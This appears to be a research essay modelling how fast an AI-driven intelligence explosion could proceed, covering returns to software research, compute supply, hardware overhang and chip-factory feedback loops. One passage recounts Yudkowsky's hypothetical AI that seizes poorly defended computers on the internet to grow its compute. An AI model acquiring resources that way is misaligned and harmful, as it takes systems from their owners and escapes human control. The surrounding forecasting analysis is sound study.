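Here *A* is software efficiency, *R* is research labour, and δ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is the discount for parallel work from the previous section. The new exponent, β, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, the percentage growth rate from the same research labour falls by a factor of 2<sup>β</sup>.

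If AI does all the research, research labour is proportional to effective compute, so R = A·C, where *C* is physical compute. As Ord shows, substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C<sup>λ</sup>·A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Dividing by *A* turns this into a growth rate:

growth rate of efficiency = δ·C<sup>λ</sup>·A<sup>λ−β</sup>

More compute always raises the growth rate, but more efficiency raises it only if λ is larger than β. The ratio *r* = λ/β is the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 0.5, the team has to quadruple its cumulative effort to double efficiency, but that only doubles its workforce, so progress slows. With fixed compute, the growth rate stays constant if *r* is 1 and keeps rising if *r* is above 1. In the example with papers, *r* is about 0.63 in the fading case and 1.71 in the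 runaway case.

This loop resembles Solomonoff's, except that the researchers improve software instead of making chips cheaper. The model also covers only how many researchers the chips can run, not how clever they are. Ord therefore thinks "labour explosion" would be a more precise name for this, and he treats the model as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

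### One large delivery

If compute suddenly increases by a factor *k*, the growth rate immediately rises by a factor of k<sup>λ</sup>, because efficiency hasn't had time to change. With a λ of 0.6, which is only an illustration, ten times the compute makes progress about four times as fast, and making it ten times as fast takes about 46 times the compute. A tenfold speed-up takes only ten times the compute if λ is 1, but 316 times if λ is 0.4.

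If *r* is below 1, progress returns to its old pace once efficiency has risen by a factor of k<sup>r/(1−r)</sup>. After a tenfold increase in computing power, that factor is 10 if *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *r* is 0.8, so the length of the burst depends greatly on *r*.

The table shows the effect of a delivery that multiplies computing power by ten, when λ is 0.6 and efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace.

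| *r* | Progress in the first six months, at the old pace | Time until progress is back to the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 months' worth | 8 months |
| 0.8 | 19 months' worth | 2.7 years |
| 0.9 | 21 months' worth | 6.1 years |
| 1 | 24 months' worth | never |
| 1.2 | 30 months' worth | never, and the pace keeps rising |

None of these cases comes close to five years' progress in six months. Even with 46 times the compute, progress slows if *r* is 0.8. It starts out ten times as fast, but the first six months bring only about three years' worth.

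When *r* is below 1, a delivery of extra compute eventually leaves efficiency permanently higher by a factor of k<sup>r/(1−r)</sup>, but growing no faster than it would have without the delivery.

The starting pace in the table is probably too slow for a team that has automated all its research. Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of eight. If a delivery of chips then raised compute tenfold, an eightfold speed-up would become about 32-fold, with automation contributing more than the chips. The burst would also fade eight times as fast, so at an *r* of 0.5 it would be over in a month.

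### Compute that keeps growing

A steady supply of new chips can prevent the fading. Once growth has settled down, efficiency grows *r* times as fast as research labour. Since research labour is effective compute, and effective compute grows through both chips and software,

growth of effective compute = growth of compute + r × growth of effective compute

which gives

growth of effective compute = growth of compute ÷ (1 − r)

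These growth rates are logarithmic, so a yearly growth factor has to be raised to the power 1/(1 − r). Suppose physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| *r* | Yearly growth of effective compute | Part due to software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5-fold | none |
| 0.5 | 6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.8 | 98-fold | 39-fold |
| 0.9 | 9,500-fold | 3,800-fold |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, but it shows how sensitive the result is to *r* as *r* approaches 1. Raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 makes yearly growth about a hundred times larger, yet that difference in *r* may be well within the error of any estimate.

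These are also long-run rates, which a team could take years to reach. If λ is 0.6 and software progress starts at its recent pace, an *r* of 0.8 gives about 20-fold growth in effective compute in the first year and 74-fold in the fifth. If *r* is 0.5, growth in software efficiency slows from its current rate of about 6.3-fold a year towards 2.5-fold, which would continue for as long as the supply of chips kept growing.

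The model also limits how quickly progress can accelerate. When *r* is at most 1, software improvements never raise the growth rate by themselves, so the pace of progress can rise only as fast as C<sup>λ</sup>. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and λ is 0.6, the pace rises by at most 73% a year and takes at least 4.2 years to become ten times as fast, or two and a half years if λ is 1. Steady growth in compute could therefore make progress extremely fast eventually, but the explosion would start slowly.

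If *r* is exactly 1, the pace keeps rising for as long as compute grows exponentially. Growth is faster than any exponential, but it doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Ord argues that modellers have neglected such growth because their usual equations, which hold compute fixed, go straight from exponential growth to growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

### When software runs away without more chips

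If *r* is above 1, progress runs away even on fixed compute, but extra chips can make this happen much sooner. Suppose *r* is 1.2, λ is 0.6, and efficiency again starts out doubling every 4.5 months. On fixed compute, progress becomes ten times as fast after almost five years, and the equation reaches infinity about six months later. After a delivery of chips that raises compute tenfold, the tenfold speedup takes less than ten months.

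For people preparing for an explosion, a wait of ten months is very different from one of five years. A team with an *r* of 1.2 might look unremarkable for years until someone gave it more chips, and observers could easily conclude that the chips had caused the runaway.

The speed of a runaway depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on their ratio, *r*. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which give an *r* of about 1.39, and find that progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half on fixed compute. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, the same speed-up takes almost three years.

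No runaway can continue forever, because the hardware limits how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden model this by lowering *r* by a fixed amount each time efficiency doubles, so that *r* reaches zero at the limit. They put the limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research, though they say this estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

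If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in doublings. The acceleration therefore ends once efficiency has risen between 10-fold and about 460-fold. Most of the possible improvement remains, but progress on fixed compute then slows, and a growing supply of chips matters again.

Growth in compute decides the outcome mainly when *r* is just below 1. Software progress then nearly sustains itself, and a growing supply of chips can keep it extremely fast when it would otherwise gradually fade. If *r* is much lower, a growing supply of chips keeps software improving, but only modestly. If *r* is above 1, software progress runs away even without compute growth, until *r* falls.

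### Estimates of *r*

The basic method compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, *r* is 1.5. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, most of them by Epoch AI. The central estimates were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem) and 0.8 for computer chess.

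They also roughly estimated *r* for algorithms of all kinds. For problems with large datasets, the median algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an *r* of around 4. They advise taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate for AI, because most of the data leave out both entirely new abilities and the improvements made after a model's main training. Their best guess was an *r* between 1 and 4. But they lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more and more compute for experiments. With this adjustment, a runaway that had seemed almost certain may well not happen.

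In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort by counting published papers in three subfields of AI. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) was entirely above 1, but the intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extended below it.

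Davidson and Houlden adjusted such estimates for compute bottlenecks and for AI becoming smarter, and got a median *r* of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. With compute held fixed, their model gives about a 60% chance that software alone would fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit at least ten years. Both probabilities include the initial speed-up from automation, so progress could be very fast for a while even if *r* is below 1.

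Tadepalli separates an efficiency return from a capability return. The efficiency return is the ordinary *r*, applied to the cost of running a model. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability return measures how fast AI raises the ceiling set by tasks that only people can do. The estimate is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

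An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, those in which both returns are above 1. Tadepalli stresses that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

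Most of the central estimates are above 1, but often only slightly, and the intervals are wide. Values just below 1, where growth in compute matters most, are well within the plausible range.

### If experiments need the chips too

The model so far treats AI labour as the only input to research. Ho and Whitfill also tried a version that combines labour with compute for experiments. They used OpenAI's figures for 2022–2025, when compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software became about three times as efficient each year. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. These figures imply an *r* of about 0.96.

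That value applies only if both inputs keep growing. On fixed compute, better software increases the labour but not the number of experiments, so only a third of the feedback remains and every estimate of *r* has to be divided by three. That puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1, even the 1.9 for language models, which becomes about 0.6.

This makes the supply of chips much more important. Suppose *r* is 1.2 before the adjustment. In the simple model, software progress runs away without any new chips, but when experiments are included, it fades on fixed compute. If compute for experiments and for AI labour both grow 2.5-fold a year, software efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate of about 6-fold a year, close to today's pace, but this growth depends on a continuing supply of chips.

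Dividing by three is probably too large an adjustment, because better software can also let experiments use less compute. If the number of useful experiments rose in step with efficiency, no adjustment would be needed. But the adjustment may be too small if labour can't make up for a shortage of experiments. Ho and Whitfill note that if sustained progress requires growth in both labour and compute, fixed compute prevents an explosion whatever the value of *r*. Whitfill and Wu got results on both sides of this question from the same companies' data, so past spending doesn't settle it.

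### Why past data can't pin down *r*

The OpenAI figures also show why *r* is so hard to estimate. Let *x* be the number of times efficiency doubles when compute doubles, and *y* the number of times it doubles when staff doubles. If both effects are steady, then in logarithms

1.3x + 0.85y = 1.1

where 1.3 is the yearly growth of compute, 0.85 that of staff and 1.1 that of software efficiency. One equation can't determine two unknowns. These three explanations fit the figures equally well:

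| Explanation of past progress | *x* (compute) | *y* (staff) | Fully automated research on fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff did everything | 0 | 1.29 | runs away |
| Each input contributed in line with its cost | 0.64 | 0.32 | fades |
| Compute did everything | 0.85 | 0 | fades, with no help from the extra AI researchers |

Once AI does the staff's work, *y* measures the returns that drive the feedback loop on fixed compute. The same record of progress therefore fits both a runaway and no useful feedback. More years of data wouldn't show which is right if compute and staff kept growing at the same rates. Researchers would need data from periods or companies in which one grew much faster than the other.

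Dividing the credit according to cost is a reasonable way to choose among these explanations if companies spend their money well. An estimate that leaves out compute gives researchers all the credit, which makes *r* look too high. Eth and Davidson suggest that scale-dependent algorithms may have contributed to this overestimate, because each increase in compute could have opened a new set of easy discoveries.

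The choice of measurements matters as much as the formula. Tadepalli collects several measures of software progress and research effort, and pairing them in different ways gives very different values of *r*:

| Yearly growth of software efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold, from the cost of running models | 2.4-fold, staff at leading companies | 1.4 |
| 2.7-fold, from the compute needed for training | 2.4-fold, staff at leading companies | 1.2 |
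| 9%, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 2.4-fold, staff at leading companies | 0.1 |
| 2.5-fold, the average of several measures | 23%, research and engineering staff across the sector | 4.4 |
| 2.5-fold, the average of several measures | 3.2-fold, staff and experiment compute combined | 0.8 |

The 0.1 is probably too pessimistic for a team that receives more chips, because it leaves out the improvements that larger scale makes valuable. It is a greater cause for concern for a team with fixed compute, though it rests on a long extrapolation from small models. The 4.4 is probably too optimistic. If a few companies with fast-growing staffs made most of the progress, the sector's average staff growth understates the effort behind it.

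Some errors make *r* look too low instead. OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Ho and Whitfill think including this outside work would show slower growth in total effort, and therefore a higher *r*. They also have only an average rate of software progress, not a reliable yearly record, so they have to assume progress was steady. That assumption is wrong if reasoning models sped up progress.

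A large delivery of chips to a team with unchanged staff would be unusually informative. The immediate change in the pace of research would show how much compute contributes. If AI already did nearly all the research, the pace over the following months would show whether better software was making up for harder problems. But Ord points out that returns measured over a finite period can't show whether growth will run away, because they may change later.

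## How suddenly a team's compute can grow

The growth model assumes that the chips can be delivered. Whether a team could get ten times the compute within a few months depends mostly on how much it already has. A small group could place the order next week, but a tenfold increase for a large company might exceed the world's supply of chips.

### The ordinary pace of supply

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

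The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Much of the difference comes from newer chips, whose better memory and faster connections help agents more than extra arithmetic would. Epoch AI expects this pace of growth to slow.

If a trend continues, the wait for a tenfold gain is

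years = ln 10 ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

This gives 2.5 years at the pace of chip sales and 1.5 years at the pace of agent capacity. Progress would take longer to become ten times as fast. With a λ of 0.6 and an *r* of 1 or less, it would take at least 2.5 years even at the pace of agent capacity.

Few industries have ever grown this fast, but the growth is still too slow for an intelligence explosion that is supposed to begin within months. To start one, a team has to increase its computing power faster than the industry does.

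### Small teams and large ones

The team of ten could get its 9,000 extra chips fairly easily. If they are Nvidia H100s rented at $2.50 an hour each, they would cost about $200 million a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that the AI chips in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, so the team would need about 0.06% of that capacity.

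Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had compute equal to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Ten times that would have exceeded the compute of all the AI chips then running in the world.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how machines might surpass people, Bostrom thought that adding hardware could be one of the easiest ways to improve an AI system, because at first it only takes money. He noted that a project that starts on a few machines can grow by several orders of magnitude with existing hardware, while one that already uses a large share of the world's computers has to wait for new factories and power stations.

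The small team's 10,000 chips are only about a tenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. OpenAI increased its compute about 17-fold over the next two years, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes about 20 months, and no intelligence explosion followed in that time. AI systems did much less of the research in those years, so the next tenfold gain could have a larger effect. But the leading companies passed the small team's level of compute long ago, so the team would probably need something besides chips, such as a better algorithm, to start an explosion.

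A large company's compute can still grow faster than the industry's for a while if the company takes chips from everyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, which is about a quarter of all the compute Anthropic had a few months earlier.

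Anthropic's spending on compute rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third. If its compute had grown at that rate and continued to, it would increase tenfold in about a year. But its compute probably grew more slowly than its spending. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic blamed a fall in its margins mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply. The hourly price of an AI chip had already risen about 30% earlier in the year, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI were the main cause.

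This kind of growth is also limited, because a company's share of the world's compute can't keep rising. Suppose two companies together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five, which leaves them little room to keep growing faster than the industry.

### Taking chips from customers

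A company can also give its researchers more compute without acquiring more chips. If it raises research's share of its compute from 10% to 50%, researchers get five times as much at once, an increase that would take about 21 months at the pace of chip sales. It can't repeat that fivefold increase, because going from 50% to 100% would only double their compute.

The leading companies have already reached that point. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and development in 2025 and the rest to serve customers. In 2024, research's share was larger. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), most of Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 went to research and training. If either company had stopped serving customers and given that compute to its researchers, they would have had at most about twice as much.

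Anthropic may also not be able to move some of that compute to research, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft use it to run Anthropic's models for their own customers. Those chips make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total. Cutting off the other customers would stop the revenue that pays the rent on Anthropic's compute. The lost revenue is probably getting larger, too, because Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute for long agent tasks, which would raise the price customers are willing to pay.

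There is more room to shift compute within research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies report how they divide their compute. Anthropic's own figures cover one week in July, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the share for AI-driven research and development as about 12%. That figure and the 6% in the title are both shares of research and development compute, so neither shows how much compute Anthropic uses for research overall. Raising the 12% to half would give AI-driven work about four times as much compute, but it would cut the compute for the company's other research by more than 40%.

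A use of compute can grow much faster when it starts very small. For example, the share of OpenAI's research compute used by its internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. That may well be the most sudden gain on record, but growth at that rate can't continue once agents use a substantial part of the total. Ending final training runs wouldn't free much compute, since they took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

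A company is also unlikely to hold a large amount of compute in reserve until AI becomes good at research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers faster, their employer has a strong incentive to increase research compute in proportion, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. Companies would then move compute to research gradually, as their AI systems improved.

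Google may be an exception. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of perhaps 4 million H100s in operation, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.6 million. If DeepMind used half of that for research, as OpenAI did, Google could have increased its research compute about fivefold by giving up its cloud business, its AI products and the systems that choose its advertisements, though its shareholders might have objected.

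### Pooling everyone's machines

A merger or a state programme could bring together more compute than any company has alone. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates and starts from OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The last column assumes that the enlarged organisation stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research.

| What OpenAI gains | Total compute, compared with before | Research compute, compared with before |
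|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but it cuts off its customers | 1 times | 2 times |
| All AI chips sold worldwide in one quarter | 3.3 times | 6.6 times |
| The compute of the other four leading labs | 3.5 times | 7 times |
| All AI compute in the United States | 6.6 times | 13 times |
| All AI compute in the world | 9.2 times | 18 times |

The American row relies on the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. About 10% has gone to China, so a Chinese programme that pooled every chip in the country would have had slightly less compute than OpenAI alone.

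These are very generous upper limits, but none reaches the 46-fold increase needed to make progress ten times as fast with a λ of 0.6. Thirteen times the research compute would make progress about 4.7 times as fast, assuming that AI could already do all the research. If λ were 1, the American programme would be enough for a tenfold speed-up, at least at first.

A lab with less compute gains proportionally more from a merger. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs by compute, would have had ten times as much after merging with the other four. But the merged company would have had only 3.5 times as much as OpenAI already did, so the world's most advanced research would have gained much less than SpaceXAI.

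Pooled chips are also less useful than the same number in one place. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, which need different low-level software, so another lab would have to adapt its programs before it could use them all. The chips would still be in data centres far apart. That matters a good deal for training one very large model, but little for running agents, which can work almost anywhere.

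### The hardware overhang

In the most dramatic proposal, a team's compute grows without any new chips. If someone invents an AI system that needs far less compute than the world already has, its owners can scale it up at once on the spare compute, called a hardware overhang.

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky added that there might also be legal ways to get a lot of computing power quickly. But he did not think more hardware would make just any program dangerous. He said he would not fear Cyc, a huge hand-built collection of common-sense facts, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

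Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg generalized the argument in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). They compared what happens when hardware or software is the last requirement for human-level AI to arrive. If hardware arrives last, the first system needs the most expensive machines in existence, and the number of copies grows only as chips get cheaper. If software arrives last, chips have already been getting cheaper for years, so people can run many copies from the start. If the price of compute halved every two years and the software came twenty years after the hardware, the same money would buy about 1,000 times as many copies.

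The argument implies that people who think AI software is very hard to write should expect human-level AI later, but also a more sudden explosion when it comes.

Bostrom thought such an overhang could make a takeoff faster. He defined the speed of improvement as the effort put into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. With plenty of spare hardware, recalcitrance is low for a while, because the owners can run more or faster copies without discovering anything new.

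The argument's weak point is its assumption that the hardware sits unused while people struggle with the software. If chips are cheap and more of them make AI better, we should expect developers to use them long before AI reaches human level. This is largely what has happened. According to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so each new generation has been trained on some of the largest machines available.

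That leaves a much smaller overhang for training. In 2024, OpenAI spent somewhat more than a twentieth of its compute on final training runs. Had it spent all of its compute on them, it could have trained a model with less than twenty times as much. By Whitfill and colleagues' slope, this would have made the model's time horizon up to about 3.9 times as long. That is a big improvement, but the company would have lost a year of experiments and all its customers.

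The overhang for running copies still exists because training creates it. As a rule of thumb, training a model on one token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, whatever the model's size. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. Working equally efficiently, the same chips could then generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or 500 billion a day. If an AI researcher used 500,000 tokens per working day, that would be enough to run a million of them. Generating text usually uses the chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency they could run 100,000.

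These numbers will keep growing. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the compute produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models.

Whether the copies cause a sudden change depends on what the previous model could do. The company could already run many agents the day before the new model finished training, so the new model mostly replaces those agents with better ones. The jump would be largest if the old model couldn't do some essential research task and the new one could. The company could then use its existing chips to run a huge number of agents on that task almost overnight.

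A much more efficient algorithm could also bring back the original overhang. Bostrom estimated in 1998 that the human brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and an H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second. If someone found software as efficient as the brain, the chips in operation at the end of 2025 could run between 300,000 and 300 million human-level minds. That increase would be sudden, but the new algorithm would have caused it. An overhang increases the effect of a software discovery, but without the discovery, people would keep using the chips for other things.

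### Power, buildings and money

A company that wants many more chips than others can spare has to wait for someone to make, house and power them. Li and Bye think the bottleneck in production is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor. They also note that slow construction could delay the use of chips even after they are made. In *Superintelligence*'s terms, recalcitrance rises again once the spare hardware is gone.

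Installation is the quickest step. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Installation can only be this fast when a building with enough electricity is ready.

Data centres have expanded surprisingly fast. Colossus 1 grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which implies a tenfold gain in just under two years. Builders can exceed the industry's average growth rate at one site by concentrating chips there, but this doesn't increase the total supply of chips.

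Electricity is a serious problem for the largest companies. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. With equally efficient chips, another tenfold increase in compute would take about 17 gigawatts more. All the AI compute in the world draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York. OpenAI forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so it may get its tenfold increase by about then, but not in a few weeks.

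Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI systems that develop their successors, also discusses these physical limits. Tom's Hardware cites the essay's references to chip fabrication and the electricity grid, and concludes that computing capacity is the binding constraint on runaway AI. That conclusion is too strong if better software can make up for a shortage of chips, but it holds for a gain from chips alone.

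The cost is just as daunting. One of the largest AI data centres, in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion and has chips equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, the extra compute for OpenAI's tenfold gain would cost nearly $800 billion. Total spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by five of the largest builders would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

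Companies can borrow, and governments can borrow more, so money alone doesn't rule out a faster build-up. But Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs have most of the world's compute, total investment would have to more than double each year to sustain fourfold annual growth in their compute, even with better chips. Investment would start from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, so this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, including chip production.

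## The loop through better chips and more factories

A team that can't get enough chips could try to have its AI systems help produce them. Forethought divides this hardware feedback into two loops: AI designs better chips for existing factories to make, or AI and robots build more factories. Either loop could keep compute growing even if algorithms stopped improving, but both depend on physical equipment that takes time to build.

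### Better chips from the same factories

The first loop starts with research, including work at Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them; and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the circuits. This research produces chips that do more arithmetic for the same money or electricity. AI companies run more or better AI systems on the new chips, then use those systems for research on the next chips.

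One turn of the loop takes many months, because manufacturers have to adapt their factories and then print a stock of chips. The delay depends on the type of invention. TSMC can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately. An improvement to ASML's machines takes longer, because ASML has to build the new machines and the factories have to install them. A discovery in materials science may take longer still.

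Manufacturing the chips is a substantial delay by itself. Around the end of 2025, the AI chips sold in three months had about a quarter of the computing power of all the AI chips in operation. If the same factories switched to a design ten times as powerful, they would need about eleven months to raise the world's AI compute tenfold, or four and a half years if the design were only twice as powerful.

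The loop could stall if people still had to do some of the research. Forethought expects AI to take over chip research later than AI research. Chip research tasks are more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't train AI models, so AI has less data to learn from. Many experiments also need real materials and machines, which makes it harder to give an AI system quick feedback.

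But the returns to chip research have been very high. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of compute per dollar. This corresponds to an *r* of 5 in the terms used for software, although the inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as thinking. If thinking accounts for only a fifth of the gains, *r* falls to 1, and better chips would no longer speed up chip research enough to cause a runaway.

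### More factories

The second loop needs materials, energy and physical labour as well as research. Robots would mine and transport the raw materials, build the factories and run them. The factories would make chips for more AI systems, which would design better robots.

Each turn of this loop takes years because building a chip factory takes years. Automating only a factory's final assembly would give a shorter turn than automating its whole supply chain, including the machines that make the machines that make ASML's equipment.

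The argument for acceleration starts from the premise that twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots in the same time. That alone gives exponential growth. For example, an automated industry that takes three years to build a copy of itself doubles every three years. If the robots also improve their own design, each doubling takes less time than the last.

Scarce materials could stall this loop, since mining gets harder as the best deposits run out. Forethought replies that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. Robotics may be a more immediate problem, because it has been one of the slower areas of AI.

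The table uses Forethought's estimates to compare both loops with the software loop. Each probability applies only if AI has taken over all the work in that loop and neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about three months | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup> times |
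| Better chips | Adapting factories and printing chips, many months | 65% | 10<sup>6</sup> times |
| More factories | Building factories, years | 80% | 10<sup>5</sup> times with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip research together, and 90% for all three loops. These are rough judgements, but the increase is plausible. The loop most likely to accelerate is also the slowest, so a high chance of acceleration doesn't imply a high chance of an explosion within a few years.

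### How far away the physical limits are

The software estimate starts from a guess that training the first AI as good as top human experts will take 10<sup>29</sup> operations. A person learns with about 10<sup>24</sup>, so AI training could become 100,000 times more efficient before it matches human learning. Forethought then allows for a further ten-million-fold improvement beyond the human brain, with very wide uncertainty.

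Forethought expects chips to improve about a hundredfold within current technology. The rest of the millionfold improvement would come from approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. An H100 draws about 700 watts and performs 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second, so each operation takes about 3.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, or 120 million times the minimum for one bit. If each operation has to erase about a hundred bits, the remaining gap is roughly a factor of a million. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow further improvement.

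The possible million-fold gain in energy efficiency is a poor guide to how much cheaper compute will get, because electricity is a small part of the price. An H100 that rents for $2.50 an hour uses about seven cents' worth of electricity in that time, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If a perfectly efficient chip cost as much to make, its users would save only about 3%. The real benefit would be larger, because less heat would also let designers fit more arithmetic into each chip.

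The energy available to run the chips limits how much growth can come from building more factories. If AI now uses about 30 gigawatts, 100,000 times as much would be 3 million gigawatts. That is about 150 times humanity's present energy use, but only about 2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so capturing all of that output from space would allow growth by a further factor of about a billion.

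Multiplied together, the three limits would let effective compute grow by a factor of 10<sup>23</sup> using energy captured on Earth. Forethought estimates how many jumps in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 this would allow, and gets about four from software, two from better chips and two from more factories. The estimate assumes that the recent relationship between compute and ability continues far beyond anything researchers have tested.

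Limits this distant would not hold back a team that wants ten times as much compute next year. They matter later, because the further away they are, the longer the loop can keep accelerating.

### Why a slow loop could become fast

The hardware loops start slowly because factories take time to produce even excellent designs. In Forethought's most gradual scenario, AI progress begins at about the pace of 2020–2024. It speeds up as better technology shortens the delays, and effective compute eventually doubles within months or less.

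Suppose an automated industry takes three years to double its compute, and each doubling takes 30% less time than the last. After about five years, the industry has completed only two doublings and would still look slow. After a little over eight years, it has completed five, and the sixth takes about six months. If no one can build a factory in less than six months, the doublings stop getting faster at that point, but compute still grows fourfold a year.

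Nobody knows how short the delay could become. Forethought notes that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days, and suggests that effective compute might conceivably double every day or so, which would be about 100 times the recent pace. The example shows that computing machinery can assemble itself quickly, but it is weak evidence about chip factories, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs and flies grow from food that other organisms have already made.

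A software explosion could also shorten the delays before the hardware loops begin. In Forethought's fastest scenario, better software raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds much quicker ways to make chips. The software explosion then causes very fast growth in compute, rather than resulting from it. If software improves only about a thousandfold before progress slows, the hardware loops start with more capable AI but may still take years to accelerate.

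### Who would control the loops

A software explosion could happen inside a single company that already has enough chips and good algorithms. It would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and leading AI companies. If the fastest company pulled far enough ahead, it could gain enormous power.

The hardware loops would spread power more widely because no single company owns all the necessary equipment. Better chips would require cooperation from companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These companies could refuse to supply the AI, though they would not control it directly. A loop that also built factories would need mines, power stations and construction companies. Forethought thinks this could favour China and the Gulf states, which can expand their industry quickly and have more permissive rules.

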